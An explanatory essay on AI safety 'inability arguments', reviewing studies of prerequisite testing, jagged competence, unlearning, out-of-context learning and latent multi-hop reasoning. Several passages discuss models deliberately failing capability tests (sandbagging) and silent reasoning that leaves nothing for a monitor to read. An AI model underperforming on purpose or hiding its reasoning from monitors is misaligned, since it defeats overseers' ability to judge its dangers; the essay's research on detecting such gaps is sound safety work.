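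Goemans and colleagues raise further doubts themselves. Skills may interact, so that separate scores understate what a model can do when it combines them. The people providing the human scores may not try as hard as a real attacker would. Evaluators may feel commercial pressure to choose tasks that the model does badly, a particular worry because an inability argument needs only a few well-chosen failures. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the tasks and asking experts to predict how results will carry over to new conditions. Both would help, but the experts would also be making their predictions without having seen the real outcome.

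The pass mark matters as much as the choice of task. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a proxy for biological weapons capability that treats a score above 50 per cent on a set of related questions as a sign of danger. On WMDP's biology questions, three models scored above 50 per cent without seeing the questions. A pass mark is useful only if someone has worked out what a model without the relevant knowledge would score on the same test, and what score would indicate that a model could make a practical difference to a person with bad intentions.

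Clymer and colleagues' best answer to these problems is to leave a margin of safety. Developers can test a model on the components of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it, to see which ones it can do. If the model can't exploit a simple flaw when someone points it out, it is far from being able to attack a well-defended network alone, and moderate errors in the extrapolation won't change that conclusion. They mention GPT-2, an early language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did with it.

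However, this only works while models fail at easy things. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but likely to stop working as models improve. They reason that a system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities.

### When developers can't rule a capability out

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicted that early safety cases would argue that a system is unable to cause unacceptable harm, and that later ones would have to argue that a capable system will not cause it. In biology, this change came quickly. O'Brien and colleagues quote three 2025 statements by developers.

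- Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months could reach its critical level for helping novices do harm.
- Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction.
- OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

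When a model passes every test of prerequisite knowledge, testers can't rule out that it has the dangerous capability, but they haven't shown that it does. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by acting as if the capability were present. This is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, and it means that a developer doesn't have to settle whether a model is dangerous before protecting against it. It also gives any company that wants to avoid the extra protections a reason to look for a prerequisite that its model fails.

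There may be few informative prerequisites left to find, at least among those a tester can put as written questions. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small compared with leading models, got 65 per cent on the robust biology questions in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 very likely have most of the same knowledge. If so, such questions are now as uninformative as questions about school physics.

If leading models still fail prerequisites, they are more likely to fail in practical work. O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse may require skills that multiple-choice questions don't measure, such as interpreting images and using tools. Testers can build proxies for these skills too, but a model can more easily recognise a realistic proxy and fail it on purpose.

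Developers have continued to test for dangerous capabilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes separate evaluations for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. The safety result in its summary is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures measure how Beam tends to respond and do not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Because Beam is an open-weight model, anyone can download it and fine-tune it to stop refusing.

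An inability argument matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't rely on refusals or monitoring once people have their own copies. It is also harder to make for these models. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep retesting a released model as people find better ways of using it, and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can retest it but can't withdraw it, so the margin of safety at release has to be large enough to cover later improvements in how people use it.

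## If a model can do the harder thing, does it know the prerequisites?

An inability argument assumes that a model that fails the easier work can't do the harder work. Researchers can't safely test this assumption on weapons, but they can test it on school mathematics, where a model can attempt everything. Cui and colleagues, who argue that mathematical dependencies apply to machines as well as people, gave eight language models a set of questions from a record of 18,066 schoolchildren's answers. The models often got a question right but some of its prerequisites wrong.

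### A test on 4,118 school questions

The questions come from an online learning platform in China. *XES3G5M* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that published the data, gives the example of a cage holding 25 chickens and rabbits with 80 legs in total, where the pupil has to find the number of rabbits. Cui and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with pictures, which left 3,103 fill-in-the-blank questions and 1,015 multiple-choice ones.

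To work out which questions depend on which, they used New York State's mathematics standards, a list of 480 concepts with the dependencies between them. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each question with the concepts it needs. Question A counts as a prerequisite of question B if every concept A needs is a prerequisite of some concept B needs. Most questions need only one concept, so this usually means comparing two concepts. The average question has 16.4 prerequisites.

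The researchers' main measure is the Prerequisite Satisfaction Ratio, which they calculate only for questions that the test-taker got right:

PSR(*q*) = |Pre(*q*) ∩ *K*| / |Pre(*q*)|

Here Pre(*q*) is the set of prerequisite questions for *q*, and *K* is the set of questions the test-taker got right. If a question has ten prerequisites and the model answered eight of them correctly, the ratio is 0.8. In a knowledge state closed under prerequisites, the ratio would always be 1.

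For the pupils, 72.7 per cent of correct answers had a ratio of 1. The figure was 48.16 per cent for the best model, Qwen3 80B, and 31 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a strict standard, since one mistake among sixteen prerequisites brings the ratio below 1. An average is easier to interpret. Cui and colleagues' "micro" average pools the prerequisites of all the correct answers and takes the share that the test-taker also got right.

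### What does a right answer add?

A model that gets 85 per cent of all questions right would have a micro ratio of about 0.85 even if its successes were unrelated to one another. The informative figure is therefore the lift, which is the micro ratio minus the plain accuracy. The table shows the lift calculated from Cui and colleagues' results. The last column divides the lift by its maximum possible value, because a model with high accuracy has little room for lift.

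| Test-taker | Accuracy | Micro ratio | Lift, in points | Share of possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 8.2 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.638 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.771 | 0.828 | 5.7 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.862 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.850 | 0.862 | 1.2 | 8% |
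| Qwen3 80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 1.4 | 19% |
| Pupils | 0.796 | 0.936 | 14.0 | 69% |

Knowing that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered a harder question correctly barely helped predict whether it would get the prerequisites right. Based on its overall accuracy alone, it would be expected to get 84.0 per cent of them right, and a correct answer to the harder question raised that only to 84.9 per cent. Qwen3 80B's lift was also small, partly because its accuracy could rise by only 7.5 points. Claude's accuracy could have risen by 16 points, so lack of room doesn't explain its small lift.

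A tester usually reasons in the other direction, from a failed prerequisite to the harder question. Bayes' theorem gives a rough answer if we assume that prerequisites are about as hard as other questions. Claude got 15.1 per cent of the prerequisites of its correct answers wrong, and 16.0 per cent of all questions wrong, so its chance of answering a harder question after failing one of its prerequisites was

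0.151 × 0.840 / 0.160 ≈ 79 per cent,

compared with 84 per cent overall. The same calculation for the pupils gives 25 per cent, compared with 80 per cent overall. If prerequisites are in fact easier than average, some of the lift comes from that alone, and a failure tells the tester even less.

### Two further comparisons

Cui and colleagues also tested whether seeing prerequisites helps a model. On 1,417 of the questions, they put three worked examples in the prompt before the question. Examples of prerequisites changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by between −0.56 and +0.70 points. Examples that used the same concept or had similar wording helped more, and random ones often did as well. The researchers conclude that models match patterns and do not draw on structured knowledge. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that already knew the prerequisites would gain nothing from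 seeing them again.

Their other test asked whether stronger test-takers know everything that weaker ones know. They took the share of the weaker one's correct answers that the stronger one also got right, and rescaled it to allow for chance:

KOC = |*K*₁ ∩ *K*₂| / min(|*K*₁|, |*K*₂|)

KOC(norm) = (KOC − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the stronger test-taker's accuracy. A rescaled value of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 means that the stronger one knows everything the weaker one does. Groups of pupils with low, medium and high ability came close to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini reached only 0.38 with each other. This works out at GPT-4.1-mini getting about 91 per cent of Claude's correct questions right, compared with 85 per cent of all questions. Open-weight models overlapped more, which the researchers put down to shared training data.

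### How far can we trust the human figures?

The contrast with the pupils is the most striking part of the study and also the least secure. Cui and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the human ratio, and no pupil answered close to all 4,118 questions. According to Liu and colleagues' data, the pupils were third-graders who answered an average of about 307 of the original 7,652 questions, or 4 per cent. If those questions had been chosen at random, a pupil would have seen, on average, fewer than one of a question's sixteen prerequisites.

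Cui and colleagues may have calculated the ratio separately for each pupil, ignoring prerequisites that the pupil never saw. A perfect ratio would then be much easier for a pupil than for a model, since the pupil would have fewer prerequisites to get wrong. But a pupil who saw only one prerequisite and got it wrong would have a ratio of 0, and Cui and colleagues report almost no human ratios below 0.2.

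It seems more likely that the researchers pooled the pupils in some way, as they did for the overlap test, where a group knows a question if more than half of its answers to it are correct. Pooling can create structure that no individual has. If a thousand pupils each got a random 80 per cent of the questions right, a pupil who answered a question correctly would be no more likely to know its prerequisites. But most pupils would get any given question right, so the pooled "pupil" would know everything and have a perfect ratio. Pooling did not help the models, because each was a single test-taker whose slips all counted.

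Timing may have put the pupils at a disadvantage, because almost all of them answered over more than a year. A child could fail a prerequisite in the autumn and learn it before getting the harder question right in the spring. The published human percentages also contain a small error, since they add up to 100.7. A fair comparison would follow individual pupils who had all answered the same questions, or pool many answers from each model.

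None of this affects the models' own lift, which needs no human comparison, but wrong concept labels might. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found 79.3 per cent of the labels correct. Each dependency requires two correct labels, so if errors are independent, only about 63 per cent of the question pairs have both labels right. A false prerequisite is an unrelated question, and enough of them would lower any test-taker's ratio towards plain accuracy.

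So the researchers repeated the analysis on the questions with verified labels. Claude's micro ratio rose to 0.863, about two points above its accuracy, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell to 0.852, almost the same as its accuracy. The gap in perfect ratios between the pupils and the best model stayed at about 25 points. Wrong labels are therefore not the main reason for the small lift.

Even a correct label can mislead, because a question may be difficult for reasons unrelated to its concept. In one example, someone plants a tree every 4 metres along a 24-metre road, with none at either end, and the pupil has to say how many fit. The answer is five, and a model that replies "six" has probably counted the gaps instead of the trees. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the question as measuring length with equal units, so the study would record that mistake as a missing prerequisite for every question that builds on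 that concept.

### Easier and harder versions of the same question

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), avoided concept labels by building each easier question into a harder one. It pairs 732 easy tasks in mathematics, programming and following instructions with harder versions. In one easy question, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the task is to find the number of bedrooms. The harder version adds two windows to every bedroom and changes the task to finding the number of windows, which requires the reasoning needed for the easier question.

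Their consistency score is the chance that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the harder one right:

CS = Σ *P*(*a*ᵢ)*P*(*b*ᵢ) / Σ *P*(*b*ᵢ)

where *P*(*a*ᵢ) and *P*(*b*ᵢ) are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard questions in pair *i*. The researchers estimated these chances by asking each question several times. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an average of 92.2 per cent across the three subjects, and the weakest model, Baichuan2 7B, scored 51.0.

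Here too, the score is more informative when compared with plain accuracy. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5 per cent of the easy tasks overall and 88.1 per cent given success on the harder version. Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, solved 34.5 and 74.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues also estimate the highest score that a model of the same ability could have reached in each case. GPT-4 Turbo achieved 34.8 per cent of the possible gain, and Llama 2 70B achieved 81.5 per cent.

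The same difference appears when a model fails the easy task. Calculated from these numbers, Llama 2 70B's chance of solving a hard programming task falls from 21 to 8 per cent if it fails the easy version, while GPT-4 Turbo's falls from 81 to 66. The weak model usually failed easy tasks because it couldn't do them, so those failures helped predict whether it could do the hard ones. Yang and colleagues read through a few of GPT-4's failures in mathematics, which looked more like carelessness. The model used Thursday's figure where it needed Tuesday's, started counting from day one instead of day zero, or carried on calculating after it had reached the answer.

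Yang and colleagues did not test any people but assumed that a careful person would score 100 per cent. Few people may be that careful, since the high school students in Falmagne and colleagues' study often made careless mistakes. The models' scores may also be too high, because the easy tasks came from public benchmarks that were probably in some models' training data.

The problem seems to shrink as models grow. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) broke 91 difficult science and mathematics questions down into simpler ones. Its measure of how far models did well on complex questions but badly on their simpler parts fell from 0.134 for Llama 2 7B to 0.044 for Llama 3 70B. Inversions are therefore rarer in stronger models, but each one is no more informative, because a strong model that fails something easy is more likely to have slipped than to lack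 the knowledge.

### Uneven abilities in newer models

Researchers call this kind of profile jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes it as "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, which users find hard to predict. The pockets are well documented. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions that students had answered. On a US medical licensing exam, more than 90 per cent of the models solved 70.4 per cent of the questions in the hardest third for students. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed.

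Holes that many models share seem to be less common. Li, Chen and colleagues looked for questions that most models failed even though they were in the easiest third for students, and found between 0 and 1.3 per cent, depending on the exam. But this count would miss a hole that only one or two models have, which is the kind someone testing a single model needs to know about.

On some tasks, different models fail on the same easy items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time in a spelling task where people found them easily. The models had these words in their vocabulary but failed to retrieve them under the task's constraints. Human difficulty ratings can also be a poor guide to model accuracy. On *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic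 grammar and usage, median accuracy was 58 per cent on questions rated easy, 50 on medium and 54 on hard.

These studies show that tasks that are easy for people may be hard for a model, but they don't show that a model can do a task while lacking a real prerequisite for it. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested this more directly on 12 models that handle images and video as well as text. They split ten tasks into steps, gave the model the right answer to a step, a wrong answer or no answer, and measured the effect on the final result.

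The step on which a model scored lowest when tested separately was rarely the one that most limited its performance on the whole task. In one task, accuracy was lowest on the fifth step, but supplying the answer to the second raised final accuracy from 27 to 65 per cent. In tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the single most useful answer gave 76 per cent of the benefit of supplying them all, while supplying the answer to the weakest step gave only 36 per cent. A model can therefore do badly on a prerequisite tested separately without this much limiting its performance on the target task. The four strongest models also lost less accuracy when the researchers withheld one answer and supplied the rest, which suggests that they could often manage without the missing answer.

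A model may also learn only the part of a prerequisite that it needs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained very small networks on an artificial game in which the correct prediction depends on one of five sums. A probe could then read the useful sum from a network's activations with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy, but the other four with only 5 to 10 per cent. A tester who asked for all five sums would probably conclude that the network couldn't add, even though it had learned the sum it used. Nobody has yet shown the same thing in a large language model, but *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a language model that gave the right final answer to a question but couldn't supply the facts that lead to it, and attributes this to a shortcut.

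The best evidence that prerequisites constrain models comes from testing models during training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters at about twenty points during training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming the "-ing" word and capitalizing it. Models mostly reached a fixed accuracy on the combined tasks only after reaching it on the components. Different models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

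This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different things. Liu, Sun and colleagues compared accuracy on whole tasks, where slips average out, while Cui and colleagues compared individual questions, where each slip counts as a missing prerequisite. Cui and colleagues also used much simpler tasks, which gave a model fewer other ways to solve them.

### What is left of the rule

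The rule that a model can't do a harder item if it fails an easier one doesn't hold for single questions. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, a failed prerequisite test lowered the probability of the target from 30 per cent to about 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on school mathematics imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.73 for one failed question, which would lower the same 30 per cent only to about 24. Even five failures would leave it at 8 per cent, assuming each one is independent evidence.

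Strong models fail questions that they have the knowledge to answer, even with no intention to deceive. This mainly weakens the premise that a system with the prerequisite would pass the test. So a tester should judge a skill by the average over many questions. If a model gets 2 per cent of refraction questions right when it is trying, it probably can't derive the shape of a rainbow. But if it gets 84 per cent right, the questions it missed are very little evidence that it can't. A low average on a large test such as WMDP is therefore much better evidence of inability than any list of easy questions that a model got wrong.

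The other premise is that the target requires the prerequisite. This is safest when the harder task contains the easier one, as the question about windows contains the question about bedrooms. Most dependencies that matter for dangerous capabilities are weaker, because they come from experts' accounts of how people do the work.

These results also make it harder to treat odd failures as a sign of sandbagging. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered harmless school questions correctly, it still got about one in seven of their prerequisites wrong, though it had no apparent reason to hide anything. A similar rate on a sensitive subject would therefore not be unusual.

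Cui and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether the same is true of them. These models probably fail so few third-grade questions that the ratio would be close to 1 whether or not their knowledge was well organised. A useful test would need questions that they often fail, with dependencies that experts have mapped as carefully as those in school mathematics. Few subjects at that level have such a map.

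## If a model knows the parts, can it produce the whole?

Passing separate tests on refraction, reflection and geometry doesn't prove that a model can explain a rainbow, partly because nobody can list everything an explanation requires. Facts are easier to study than skills because, when two facts logically imply a third, we know the parts are sufficient. We then only need to find out whether the model, or a person using it, can combine them.

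### Deleted facts that still follow

The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything you can derive from it by applying a given list of rules as many times as necessary. Suppose a model knows three facts about an invented family:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

Suppose also that the family has no stepchildren, so if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. A developer now deletes from the model the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. Anyone can still deduce it, because the model retains the facts that Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. To prevent this, the developer also has to delete one of those two facts.

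The example comes from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, who turned the idea into a test of unlearning. Let *K* be the facts the model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removes, *R* the rules, and Ω the deductive closure. The unlearning of a fact *k* is deep if

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

which means that *k* doesn't follow from what is left. The unlearning is superficial if the model no longer gives *k* directly but *k* still follows. A set of deletions that achieves deep unlearning is minimal if restoring any one of them would make *k* derivable again.

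Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 700 facts about 100 invented people. They also wrote 48 rules about family relationships. They then tried to make the models forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the chosen text less likely. It could remove a single fact with little damage to the others.

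Deep unlearning was much harder, because removing a single fact could require removing more than ten others. No method removed 80 per cent of a minimal set while keeping 80 per cent of the model's other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77 per cent of the other facts. Even the 80 per cent removal target was lenient, because removing less than a whole minimal set always leaves some way to derive the fact.

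These figures describe what follows from the model's knowledge under the rules. They don't show that the model could apply the rules itself.

### Can someone else work out the missing fact?

Strict rules rarely exist for deriving one real-world fact from others, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a second language model to make the inferences. They took 200 facts that each of two models knew, applied unlearning, and questioned the unlearned model about related people, places and organisations to build a small network of facts it still held with reasonable confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then used only those facts to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly they supported the deleted one.

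The researchers compared how far unlearning reduced this rating with how far it reduced the model's confidence in the fact itself. Including related facts made unlearning look at least 20 per cent less effective in most settings, and over 30 per cent less effective in more than half. On Qwen2.5 7B, for example, one method scored 0.389 when only the fact itself was considered and 0.244 when related facts were included, where 1 would be complete forgetting. The model gave the same answers as before to 94 per cent of neighbouring questions, so most of the evidence around the deleted facts was still available.

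In one case, a model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects designed Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the architects to Brookfield Office Properties, and linked that company to the building as its owner. The evaluator inferred the missing fact from these two links, which is a reasonable guess but not a deduction, since architects don't design every building a client owns.

Wei and colleagues checked 50 of the evaluator's judgments by hand and found that none used outside knowledge. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. However, the evaluator was given the fact to look for, so the study shows how well the remaining facts support a known answer. Finding an unknown answer is harder, because someone who didn't already suspect that B+H designed the building would have to notice the connection among up to a hundred others.

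In a newer study, *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these supporting facts as well, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The researchers searched each model for paths of facts like this that led back to the forgotten one, then used a minimum cut to choose which facts to delete. A minimum cut breaks every path while keeping the total weight of the deleted facts as low as possible. Each fact's weight was the model's confidence in it, on the assumption that well-established facts are more useful to keep.

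The table shows their gradient ascent results on 100 facts per model. The forgetting score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how far unlearning broke the paths to a fact.

| Model | Facts deleted | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Target only | 0.552 | 89% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
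| Gemma 4 31B | Target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 91% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Target only | 0.799 | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 71% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 75% | 89% |

Gemma got a perfect forgetting score, but it also failed every question on the reasoning test, and none of its answers to neighbouring questions stayed the same. It still did almost as well as before on a test of general knowledge. The minimum cut did much less damage but left many paths open. Even Qwen's score of 0.926 may still let someone infer a fact, since a person needs only one path. The researchers' map of the novels contains about 32 valid paths for each fact tested on Qwen. If each path were either broken or untouched, a score of 0.926 would leave about two of them.

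Neither study tested whether an unlearned model would reconstruct a fact by itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UIPE* that it can. They taught Llama 2 7B personal facts about 12 invented people, such as a patient's diabetes, and taught one version related facts too, such as the patient's insulin injections. After they applied unlearning to the personal facts alone, the version trained on related facts retained more of the personal facts. They conclude that it was inferring the personal facts from the related ones, such as diabetes from insulin injections. But the extra training may instead have reinforced the personal facts, which would also make them harder to remove.

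### Facts that no document states

In all these experiments, the fact that the model was supposed to forget had appeared in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* tested whether a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states. This matters for data filtering because a developer can remove every page that states a dangerous fact and still leave hints to it scattered across thousands of harmless pages.

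*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five experiments. In the best known, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of these places to a real city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identifies the place. One distance puts it somewhere on a circle, and three are usually enough to locate it.

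When asked for the real names of the five unknown cities, the model was right 56 per cent of the time on average. It also gave the correct local food a probability of 57 per cent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. It wrote out no reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the distances. An ordinary GPT-3.5 failed with up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, again with no written reasoning allowed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training.

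In another experiment, models trained on examples that each gave the result of one coin flip could tell a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition.

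This ability was unreliable. Models struggled with the more complicated functions, and did only six percentage points better than the baseline when they had to apply one learned function after another. When the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models did better than chance but badly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both.

The training data was also unusually helpful. The model saw about 5,000 statements about each unknown city, all with the same label, and it already knew a great deal about Paris. It only had to connect a new name to a familiar place. To piece together a dangerous method, a model would have to construct something it had never encountered from hints buried in unrelated text. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to manage this. So the experiments show that a model can know a fact its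 training text never states, but they don't estimate how often a model fills such gaps by itself.

### Answering without written reasoning

A model that knows a fact often can't produce even very simple consequences of it. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one, each always stated in the same order. When the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

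GPT-4's knowledge of real people shows a similar pattern. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The problem disappears when the prompt states who the celebrity's parent is, so GPT-4 could make the inference but couldn't recall the fact when given only the parent's name.

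Later work supports this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to the order of words in training and finds that models trained on both orders largely avoid it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that even models trained to answer in both directions store each direction separately. A tester should therefore ask for a fact in both directions before concluding that a model lacks it.

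Combining two different facts is harder. Researchers call each fact in a chain a hop, so going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year takes two hops. A model that reasons in writing can write the author's name first and then use it to find the birth year. Without written reasoning, it has to find both in a single pass through its layers, the successive stages of its computation.

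*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o pairs of invented facts. The models did well at combining two facts from separate documents when they wrote out the steps, but couldn't do it otherwise. If one of the two facts was real and they already knew it, they could combine the facts without writing out the steps. This fits the result with the unknown cities, because naming a typical food of City 50337 requires combining a new fact with one the model already knew.

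*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) explains the failure using a small network trained from scratch on artificial facts. In terms of the book example, the lower layers find the author, and the upper layers must then find the birth year. But if the network was trained on the birth year only as a separate fact, the lower layers learned to look it up, and the upper layers learned only to pass on the result. So the network stored both facts but answered at about chance. When the researchers made it run the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the lookup ability of the first, it succeeded on every type of chain they tested.

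Some apparent successes don't involve combining facts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year may answer "the United States" just because her name and that country often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions where the starting point and the answer might have appeared together in training.

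*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, also tried to prevent such shortcuts. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought, or written reasoning. A typical question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Gemini got 34 per cent on three hops, and every model was at or near chance on four.

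These figures depend heavily on elicitation. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 per cent. The added numbers give the model no new information, but they do give it more room to compute.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 informal questions, with reasoning switched off. In one set, the models must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor has an airport named after him, and the questions identify that airport less and less directly.

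| How the question identifies the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra can presumably give Einstein's birthplace, so its fall from 62 to 20 per cent is probably due to the length of the chain, not a missing fact. The samples are small, at 20 or 50 answers per question. According to the post, Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol, and Astra may benefit from running the same layers more than once, as Zhang and colleagues' network did.

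Smaller models still do this very poorly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the other three was born. No model reliably did better than guessing, although the prompt contained all the necessary information.

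A tester who relies on quick answers can therefore badly underestimate what a model could work out from what it knows. Silent inference also matters because it leaves nothing for a monitor to read. The post on GPT-6 Astra includes a guess that simple sandbagging takes zero to three hops, which would put it within reach of several current models.

### Does written reasoning close the gap?

The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model answers each part correctly but gets the combined question wrong. If *f* takes a book to its author and *g* takes an author to a birth year, the model in such a case can go from *x* to *f*(*x*) and from *f*(*x*) to *g*(*f*(*x*)), but not from *x* to *g*(*f*(*x*)). Press and colleagues described this gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*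 (2025) confirms that it persists in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Many of these failures happen because the model has to answer immediately, but letting it reason in writing first doesn't remove them all. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested questions that combine a step of common sense with a step of arithmetic. Models usually got both steps right when asked about them separately, but solved only 51 per cent of the combined questions, an average gap of 29 per cent. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, had as large a gap as ordinary ones.

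The gap in mathematics is also large, though some of it comes from faulty marking. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies 33 to 48 per cent of problem families as composition gaps, depending on the model. A review found that 22 to 29 per cent of these cases were marking or formatting errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. Without these errors, the range was 24 to 37 per cent.

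The researchers then took 18 problems they had confirmed as real failures and gave another model, Qwen3 8B, an outline of the solution and the answer to every intermediate step. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. This suggests that the original model often lacked a plan. A person with a plan could supply it, so the model's failure to solve a problem alone would be weak evidence of what the two could do together.

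A more basic failure occurs when a model can state a rule but doesn't follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme and then writes lines that don't rhyme. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend. We usually accept a good definition as proof of understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will include that mistake in their definition. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, an exam that reliably tests people may not reliably test models.

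The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 55 per cent, but that rate is scaled so that random guessing counts as 100 per cent, which means the models got about 27 per cent of the yes-or-no questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the only model identifiable by name as a reasoning model, did no better overall than the others.

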